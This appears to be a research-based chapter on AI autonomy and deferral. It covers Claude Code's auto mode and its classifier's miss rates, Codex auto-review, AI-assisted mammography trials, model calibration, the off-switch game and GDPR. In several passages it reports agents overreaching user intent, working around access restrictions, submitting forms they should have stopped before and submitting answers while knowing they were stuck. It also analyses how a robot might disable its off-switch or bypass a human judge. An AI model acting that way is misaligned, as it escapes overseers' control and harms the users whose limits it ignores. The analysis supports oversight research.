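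Users can also switch modes with a keystroke. In plan mode, Claude studies the project and proposes a plan, which the user can send back with changes. When the user approves the plan, they choose whether Claude carries it out in auto mode or asks for approval of each edit. A session can so move from a shared decision about what to build to autonomous execution of the details. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found a similar division in practice. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

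### From option to default

Auto mode began on 24 March 2026 as an optional preview for customers on one business plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became available to all users on 10 July. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when used interactively in a terminal or the VS Code editor, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, where sessions start in manual mode.

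On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps the following week, on the same three plans. The browser version already had a similar automatic mode, which goes back to asking about each step if Claude keeps getting blocked, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*.

### Do people read what they approve?

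Anthropic justified the new default partly with data on how people used the old one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, and suggests that many users were clicking out of habit. That figure alone is weak evidence of habit, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reviewer would have approved nearly all of them too. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, which is stronger evidence. People may read a plan more closely because it comes up less often and matters more, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

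Planting mistakes is a better test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends doing this and also recording how quickly people approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them.

Anthropic tested how often people and auto mode stop a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. Partway through a programming session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

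The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Having these testers check everything the classifier passed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Their catch rate was also close to the 14 percent at which recommendation was never the cheapest mode in the earlier cost calculation.

The gap is so large that it probably reflects a real difference, but its size may not carry over to ordinary work. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command and knew less about what was normal there. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The test also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas many harmful actions look routine.

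Anthropic's earlier evaluation of the classifier covers some of those harder cases. It used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The evaluation did not test people on the same actions, so it does not show whether they would have missed fewer.

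The same evaluation shows what Anthropic gave up to reduce interruptions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks, as released | 0.4% | 17% |

If the classifier blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, it would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 of them, and the user would soon be approving prompts again. At 0.4 percent, it would reach the limit after about 5,000. The second check therefore makes long autonomous sessions practical, but it lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common and how harmful these actions are, which the 52 cases don't measure.

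Evidence from ordinary use agrees with the test with paid testers, but it is weaker. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and one mode may have led to more flags than the other, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

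Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. It wrote in its earlier account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a user who reads every prompt carefully. Users can combine manual review with auto mode by adding a rule that requires a prompt before certain commands. With far fewer prompts, they should also find each one easier to take seriously.

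### Similar results at OpenAI

OpenAI released a comparable feature for its programming agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, an enclosed area that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it wants to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company:

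- 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review.
- 713 left the sandbox with the reviewing agent's approval.
- 7 met with a refusal. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of them and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3. The reviewing agent approved 99 percent of requests, slightly more than the 97 percent that Claude Code's users approved, but it refused 90.3 percent of artificial test cases in which an agent overreached. A high approval rate can therefore come from good review as well as from careless clicking.

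These figures also come from a developer testing its own product. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer guarantees nothing, and that the ratios vary with the task and the limits of the sandbox. They do not report how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

### What users do when they control the switch

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's field study of early 2026, shows how people controlled Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users.

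Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise Claude as they gain experience, from checking each action before it happens to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may occur because users who have turned approval off can no longer stop Claude by refusing its next action, so they have to interrupt it. The study also compares people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions are probably the ones who found Claude most reliable to begin with.

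Even experienced users let about nine turns in ten run without interruption, and most correction seems to come later. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with several programming agents from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns but objected to the agent's work afterwards in another 45.7 percent, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. Correcting an agent afterwards works for code that a programmer can rewrite, but it doesn't help if the agent has deleted a database.

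Users also did not supervise complex work more closely. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex. The grid of complexity and data maturity would suggest more human involvement in the complex tasks, unless they had better data. Anthropic offers the practical explanation that approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds of them.

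Inconvenience also led many people to remove the checks altogether. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Trębacz and colleagues report similar habits among Codex users at OpenAI. Users therefore switch modes out of annoyance as well as trust, and too many prompts can drive them to a mode that has none. For people who had removed the checks, auto mode adds one back.

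Claude started some of the switches itself. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35 percent of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stopped to ask, although about 69 percent of their data came from Claude Code. The users they studied were early adopters on public projects, which may explain part of the difference. Auto mode probably makes such questions rarer, because it encourages Claude to keep working without asking. The new default may therefore have reduced both the approvals that people barely read and the questions they might have wanted to answer.

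### Decision referral in breast-cancer screening

In Germany's breast-cancer screening, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. Only about 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so most of the work is confirming that women don't have it.

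Decision referral was an early proposal for sharing breast cancer screening between radiologists and AI. The system uses two thresholds to identify scans it can classify as normal or suspicious with high confidence. It decides those itself and refers the rest to a radiologist. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on past scans from the German programme. The table gives results from two sites whose scans were not used to train the AI. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

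| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall, but the two together did better than either alone because the AI decided only the scans on which it was most reliable. It correctly cleared 63 percent of scans without a radiologist. Learning to defer uses the same principle, but the thresholds here used only the AI's confidence and not the radiologist's likely error on each scan.

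Leibig and colleagues simulated this way of working by combining the AI's answers with decisions that radiologists had made years earlier. They assumed that nobody would overrule the AI when it was confident. They also left out cancers that the original screening had missed, so they could not measure how many of those the AI would also miss. Vara, the company that makes the system, paid for the study.

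### PRAIM: two readers and a safety net

PRAIM tested a version of Vara's system in routine German screening between 2021 and 2023, with 119 radiologists and more than 460,000 women. The AI marked scans it classified as clearly normal, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert pointed to the area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

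Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when using the AI, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom worked for Vara, adjusted for this statistically. More than half of the additional cancers were very early growths inside the milk ducts, some of which would never have become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was smaller and not statistically significant.

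The AI marked 59 percent of the scans in the supported group as normal, about 155,000. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found cancer in 20. Reading each of these scans once, at the average of 39 seconds, would take about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found. The safety net, by contrast, led to 204 cancer diagnoses from 2,233 alerts.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans marked normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, almost the same as the 17.6 percent increase in the study, and recalls would have fallen by 15 percent. This is a good reason to test autonomous execution on these scans, which the study did not do. The calculation counts only cancers that somebody found, and some women whose scans both the AI and the radiologists cleared may have developed symptoms later.

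### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial addressed both weaknesses by assigning women to the two groups at random and following them long enough for cancers that screening had missed to appear. Its AI system, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describe this design.

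*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 with standard double reading. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the later analysis of screening results, the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0, which is 29 percent higher with AI support, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. If that reduction came only from dropping second readings, about one scan in eight still had two readers.

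The latest results concern interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next and are the best available sign of what screening missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that their rate was 12 percent lower with AI support. The trial was designed to show only that the rate was not meaningfully worse, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points, while specificity was 98.5 percent. This is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two on most scans, but much weaker evidence that AI can safely replace the remaining radiologist.

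A new software version can also change which cases a switching rule sends to a second reader, even if nobody edits the rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on past Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent with the version used in the MASAI trial. Both gave it to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. A rule that assigns two readers to scans with a score of 10 therefore selects different women after the update. The change looks like an improvement, but the trial's evidence on missed cancers comes from the older version.

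### Less human reading is not autonomy

In MASAI, human checking switched between two levels, while in PRAIM the number of readers stayed the same. In both, a radiologist looked at every scan before a woman learned that it was clear, so both stayed in recommendation mode or close to it. The decision referral that Leibig and colleagues simulated would be autonomous execution for the scans that nobody reads, as would PRAIM's calculation without human readers.

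The line between modes is less clear in practice. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that the AI had marked normal and 30 seconds on scans with no mark. The scans marked normal may have been easier to read. But if radiologists come to expect nothing in them, their reading could turn into the kind of approval that Claude Code's testers gave. One way to check would be to insert scans with known cancers among those marked normal.

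The last reader matters partly because AI makes a different mix of mistakes from radiologists. A modelling study, *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (2026), estimated that reading by AI alone would miss the fewest cancers, 85 against 144 with conventional reading, but would cause many more false alarms. AI-assisted reading offered the best value for money. These projections cover only one country, but they suggest that a radiologist may be useful mainly for sparing healthy women unnecessary tests.

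### Why the two deployments differ

| | Claude Code | Breast-cancer screening |
|---|---|---|
| **Complexity** | Long chains of dependent actions in a project that changes as the agent works | One question about a fixed set of images, though the signs can be subtle |
| **Delay of outcomes** | Seconds for a failed test, perhaps months for a security flaw | Weeks for a recalled woman, two years or more for a missed cancer |
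| **Reversibility** | Most edits are easy to undo, but some deletions and disclosures are permanent | A needless recall causes temporary harm, but a missed cancer can grow |
| **Data maturity** | Vast records of actions, few confirmed examples of dangerous ones, frequent new models | Over a million past scans with known results, a stable task, occasional new versions |

Claude Code has moved much further towards autonomous execution than screening has, even though screening looks like the better candidate on complexity and data maturity alone. Screening is a more uniform task, has better records, and has been tested in a randomised trial.

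Reversibility explains part of this. In Anthropic's field study, only 0.8 percent of the actions that customers' agents took appeared to be irreversible. That figure came from the company's own model and covers many kinds of agent, but it is consistent with a design that lets project edits through and concentrates its checks on other actions. A wrong all-clear in screening can't be undone the way an edit can, because the woman goes home and may not return for two years.

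The quality of the human check explains more. A single radiologist found 87 percent of the cancers that two readers found together, while Anthropic's testers caught 14 percent of dangerous commands. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but it is clear enough that the radiologist was the better check. Removing a radiologist means losing a trained person who examines the evidence directly, whereas a permission prompt often adds little more than a click.

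AI software can also change faster than it can be evaluated. Counting interval cancers in MASAI took years, and newer software was available by the time the results were. Claude Code changes even faster. Its classifier missed 17 percent of overreaching actions when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default. The newer model may well be better, but finding out by how much would require rerunning the 52 cases. Neither deployment has a published rule that restores human review when the evidence for its autonomy becomes out of date. Claude Code returns control after twenty blocked actions, and MASAI adds a reader at a score of 10, but both triggers respond to the current case and rely on the AI's own assessment of it.

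## Can an AI system judge when it should hand over?

The insurer's choice of mode for a single claim depends on *p*, the probability that the AI is wrong. The AI can estimate *p* itself, but handing over based on that estimate works only if the estimate matches how often the AI is wrong.

### What calibration measures

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the insurer's system gives each of 1,000 claims one of three confidence levels, first in an ordinary month and then after a storm.

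| Stated confidence | Claims | Right in an ordinary month | Right after a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 588 (98%) | 510 (85%) |
| 90% | 300 | 270 (90%) | 225 (75%) |
| 70% | 100 | 70 (70%) | 60 (60%) |

In the ordinary month, the system is perfectly calibrated. At the earlier prices, the insurer should let the system settle claims in the first group on its own, use recommendation for the second group and reach a shared decision on the third. If the insurer keeps these modes after the storm, it pays 8 euros too much for each claim in the first group and 3 euros too much for each in the second, for a total of 5,700 euros.

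After the storm, higher confidence still goes with higher accuracy. The ability to rank cases this way is called discrimination, and it is separate from calibration. A system that gave 92.8 percent confidence for every claim in the ordinary month would be perfectly calibrated overall, but the insurer could not use its confidence to decide which claims to hand over.

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

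### Why confidence fails on unfamiliar cases

A model's confidence reflects patterns in its training data. In the insurer's old claims, a wet floor under a washing machine almost always meant a burst hose. After a storm, a similar photograph may show rainwater that came in under the door. The model's confidence stays high because the photograph still matches the old pattern, even though that pattern no longer predicts the cause.

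The insurer can correct poor calibration by comparing the system's stated confidence with audited results, but the correction holds only for claims like the audited ones. Deferral matters most for claims unlike the audited ones, such as those that follow a storm, because the system tends to be wrong about them more often and its confidence in them is hardest to correct.

*Blind Spots* (2026) shows a mild version of the problem. Language models predicted their success on jobs done by typing commands into a computer. On the easier of two sets, predictions exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model, and by 38 points for Qwen3.5-9B, the worst. On the harder set, every model lowered its predictions, but by less than its success rate fell, so the gaps grew by 2 to 3 points. A harder set of similar jobs is a much smaller change than a storm, so the test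 gives little evidence of how badly confidence can fail on new kinds of cases.

### Predicting success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. After a model had written a patch (a proposed change to the code), a separate run of the same model reviewed the patch and estimated the probability that it worked. Another run estimated the probability of success before any work began, based on the task description and the existing code.

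| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Discrimination before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after seeing the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

These estimates would be a poor trigger for handing over. If a company had released every patch with an estimate of at least 70 percent and sent the rest to a programmer, it would have released 72 percent of the patches that failed.

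All three models are now several releases old. Newer models succeed more often, so the gap between prediction and result shrinks even for a model that always predicts success. Being better at telling apart the tasks it will solve and the tasks it will fail would be stronger evidence of a model's self-knowledge, but this skill doesn't reliably improve with general ability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compared Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. All were overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Only the Claude models showed a trend towards better estimates as general ability rose.

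In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. The team chose contracts so that a model could solve about half, so accepting all of them earned nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

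All the models made approximately rational choices given their own estimates. Their mistakes came mainly from estimates that were too high, which suggests that better calibration would directly improve decisions about when to decline. But this experiment stated the penalty for failure and offered an explicit option to decline, and most work does neither.

### Asking for what is missing

An agent may also need to hand over one question while keeping the rest of the task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information removed or obscured. For example, one database task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how short a quick stop was. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps.

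The table shows the share of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing. "Gaps found" is the share of missing pieces of information that it asked about.

| | Databases: all information | Had to ask | Gaps found | Programming: all information | Had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
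| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The fall in completed tasks overstates how bad the agents were at asking for missing information, because they needed every missing piece to complete a task. An agent that finds each piece 61 percent of the time will find all four in a task only 14 percent of the time. The share of missing pieces found is a fairer measure, and no model reached 40 percent on programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that programming has so many common patterns that models make a plausible guess instead of asking.

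Asking more questions wouldn't necessarily help. On programming tasks, only 26 percent of Claude's questions concerned a real gap. The rest wasted its colleague's time, and Claude still missed most of what it needed.

Asking everything at the start doesn't solve the problem either. Claude found 61 percent of the gaps in a database task when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. Many gaps become visible only after work has begun, when a wrong assumption may already have shaped it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that benchmarks for long tasks don't vary when clarification is given, so they can't show how much a late answer harms the work.

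### Stopping when stuck

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's confidence falls when a task is going badly. Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chances of success after every step of 499 programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they failed.

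Kaddour and colleagues found the reverse when a separate run of the same model judged unfinished work. Confidence fell during 97 percent of Claude's tasks and 71 percent of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimated chance of success was 17 percent, below its true success rate of 27 percent. A rule that stopped work when confidence fell would therefore also have stopped many attempts that went on to succeed. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also differed in who judged the work. A reviewer may rate half-finished code lower than the agent writing it would, because of its loose ends.

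The number of steps an agent has taken can predict failure better than its stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small, untrained agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Within a task, stated confidence scored about 0.65 for discrimination between success and failure, while the number of steps taken so far scored 0.75 for one agent and 0.68 for the other. The insurer could likewise hand over any claim that has taken three times as many steps as usual, whatever the system's confidence.

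Without such a limit, an agent can spend a long time improving something that doesn't work. *ResearchGym* (2026) tests agents on AI research. One agent described its work as being in a strong state without comparing its average score, about 17, with the standard method's 3,395. Agents in the test tended to blame poor results on settings or training time rather than question their approach.

An AI system may recognise a problem and still not stop. Trinh and colleagues examined cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to do what the task required. In 45 percent of them, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Better calibration would not have fixed these failures, because the model had already recognised that it was stuck.

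### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives a theory of when a system has a reason to defer. In its model, a robot is unsure how valuable an action would be to a human. The robot aims to maximise value for the human, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The expected values are:

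- **Acting at once:** 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- **Switching off:** 0.
- **Deferring to a perfect judge:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the judge allows the good action and stops the bad one.

If the judge makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, deferring is worth

7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This is more than 1 when *e* is below 46 percent. So the robot gains by deferring even to a mediocre judge, and it needs no separate instruction to accept being stopped.

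The gain from involving the judge depends on how uncertain the robot is. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is worth +10, the judge can add much less.

| | 70% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 1 | 9.7 |
| Deferring to a perfect judge | 7 | 9.9 |
| Highest cost of asking at which deferral pays | 6 | 0.2 |
| Highest error rate of the judge at which deferral pays, if asking is free | 46% | 2% |

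Overconfidence can therefore lead a robot to act when it should defer. If the robot estimates a 99 percent chance that its action is right, but the estimate should be 70 percent, and asking reduces the payoff by 0.5, it will act at once. Its estimated payoff is 9.7, but the actual average is 1, and deferring would have given 6.5.

An inattentive judge has a similar effect. Suppose the judge allows every good action but stops only 14 percent of bad ones, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Deferring is then worth 1.84, only 0.84 more than acting.

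Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Gain from deferring = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] is how quickly, on average, that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worth more when the robot is uncertain and the human's decision depends on how good the action is. A human who decides by tossing a coin has an E[π′] of zero and overrules the robot half the time, so deferring to them only loses value unless μ is zero.

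In theory, a system should have an accurate estimate of its uncertainty rather than the highest possible one, and in practice that again depends on calibration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants creates less value, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. An insurer's system that was uncertain about everything would hand over every claim.

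### Objections to the theory

The main objection is that the game assumes much of what designers need to achieve. The robot's goal is already to serve the human's interests, and it is uncertain only about what they are. A system with a different goal lacks this reason to defer. If the insurer's system assigns a fixed value of +10 to closing a claim quickly, a handler who stops the payment can only reduce the result from +10 to 0, so its calculation favours not asking.

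Even a system with the right goal needs a suitable prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the prior explicit by having chance select the action's value before the robot moves. If the robot's prior gives zero probability to the action being harmful, the robot will attribute the judge's refusal to a mistake by the judge and learn nothing about its own error.

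Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply in part that a system should be designed to be uncertain about its goal, so that it keeps learning what the goal is and treats a human's refusal as evidence about it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends this to a human who first communicates preferences, which the robot uses to estimate what the human wants. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, so the paper warns against machine learning models that ignore uncertainty. These results explain why uncertainty is useful, but not how to give a system the right goal or prior.

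Another weakness is that the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. They also analyse a single decision, whereas a system that handles thousands of cases may become more certain as it goes. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents risk catastrophe unless the number of questions they ask keeps growing in proportion to the work. If a system's incentive to defer fades as it becomes more certain, it might not ask enough questions.

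In the basic game, the human knows what the action is worth. Under partial observability, each side sees only part of the situation, so deferring can lead to a worse result even when both want the same outcome and reason well. Suppose the insurer's system has read an assessor's report that the handler can't open. With the report, a payment has a 95 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 5 percent chance of being worth −20, so its expected value is 8.5. The handler has only the photographs, which suggest even odds and an expected value of −5, and refuses. Deferring therefore yields 0 instead of 8.5. Sending the report with the proposal solves this case. But a system that overrates what only it has seen can use the same reasoning to bypass a handler who is right.

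Today's language models do not contain an explicit prior over human goals, so the theory applies to them only loosely. It fits the contract experiment fairly well, since models declined more work once they had reason to expect failure. It is a poor fit for the cases in which Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted anyway, behaviour that training may explain.

### How training can discourage handing over

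Suppose a developer trains the insurer's system by giving it 1 point for a correct settlement and 0 for a wrong settlement or a handover. Guessing then scores higher on average than handing over, even if the guess has only a 5 percent chance of being right.

If a wrong settlement instead loses *k* points, and a handover still scores 0, guessing scores better on average than handing over only when the probability of being right is above *k* / (1 + *k*). Matching the insurer's limit of an 8.3 percent error rate for autonomous execution requires *k* = 11. If the developer also deducts 3 points for each handover, to stop the system from bothering people, the threshold falls from 91.7 to 66.7 percent, and the system learns to settle claims that it has almost a one-in-three chance of getting wrong.

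Common benchmarks resemble the first of these scoring rules. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asks about it to make sure. They argue that ordinary training has the same gap, because it rewards finished tasks and answers people prefer without penalising an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

They also rewarded good questions directly during training. An agent based on Qwen3 32B gained 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Counting only the points for each question, asking gains points on average when the question has more than a 25 percent chance of being relevant. Training on 120 tasks improved the agent's questions and the share of tasks it completed. An agent trained only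 on database tasks also improved on programming tasks, and vice versa. This transfer suggests that the agent learned something more general than which database questions to ask, though each test used only 30 tasks.

Rewards for completion can also discourage an agent from stopping at a restriction, since working around it may earn the reward and stopping does not. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, mentions another incident, in which Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal. Training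 may not be the whole cause, because an agent can also mistake a deliberate limit for a technical fault. Either way, the agent tried to get past the limit when it should have handed over.

### Self-assessment or a separate check

The acting model has the most context, including which files it read, what it tried and which assumptions it made. But those assumptions shape its judgement of the result. If the insurer's system has misread clause 14, it will probably misread it again when it checks the payment. A separate check can avoid some of these mistakes, but it may lack the facts needed to judge whether the action was appropriate. Auto mode's classifier has this problem when it lacks information about the user's systems.

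More context does not guarantee a better judgement. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, estimates made before the work were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures than reviews of the finished patch for all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In one task, the early estimate was a 45 percent chance of success, because the model could not confirm the exact name of a browser setting. A reviewer then saw a tidy patch and estimated 82 percent, but the patch failed.

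The checker's instructions also matter. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to find bugs before estimating the chance of success, the share of failed patches given at least a 70 percent chance fell from 72 to 45 percent. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for failed patches than for good ones, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. GPT lowered its estimates equally for both, so the instruction didn't help it tell them apart. A standard statistical correction based on known results calibrated GPT's estimates far better, but such a correction can't improve how the estimates rank the patches. With discrimination of only 0.58, most corrected estimates would be close to the average success rate of 35 percent and give little help in choosing which patches to hand over.

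Using a different model for the check removes only some of the shared mistakes. GPT rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than another model's, which is a reason not to let it check itself. But Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and every combination was overconfident. In 87 percent of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether the task would succeed, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. The insurer should therefore not treat agreement between models as independent confirmation.

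The two kinds of check can still work together if either one can trigger a handover. Suppose self-assessment flags 40 percent of the system's wrong settlements and a separate model flags 70 percent. If their misses are independent, the two together flag 82 percent. If the separate model catches every mistake that self-assessment catches, the total stays at 70 percent, and any flags raised only by self-assessment are false alarms. The insurer can measure how much the two overlap by running both on claims with known mistakes, including some from past storms.

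## Who may change the mode, and who answers for the result?

European data protection law treats decisions by people and by software differently, so changing the mode can change an organisation's legal duties to the people it decides about. Suppose the insurer's handlers decide claims for slow leaks with advice from the system, and the insurer then lets the system decide them alone. The customers may gain new legal rights, even if every claim ends the same way as before.

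### When a recommendation is a decision in law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. It must also explain the logic involved.

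In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU considered where automated decisions begin. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

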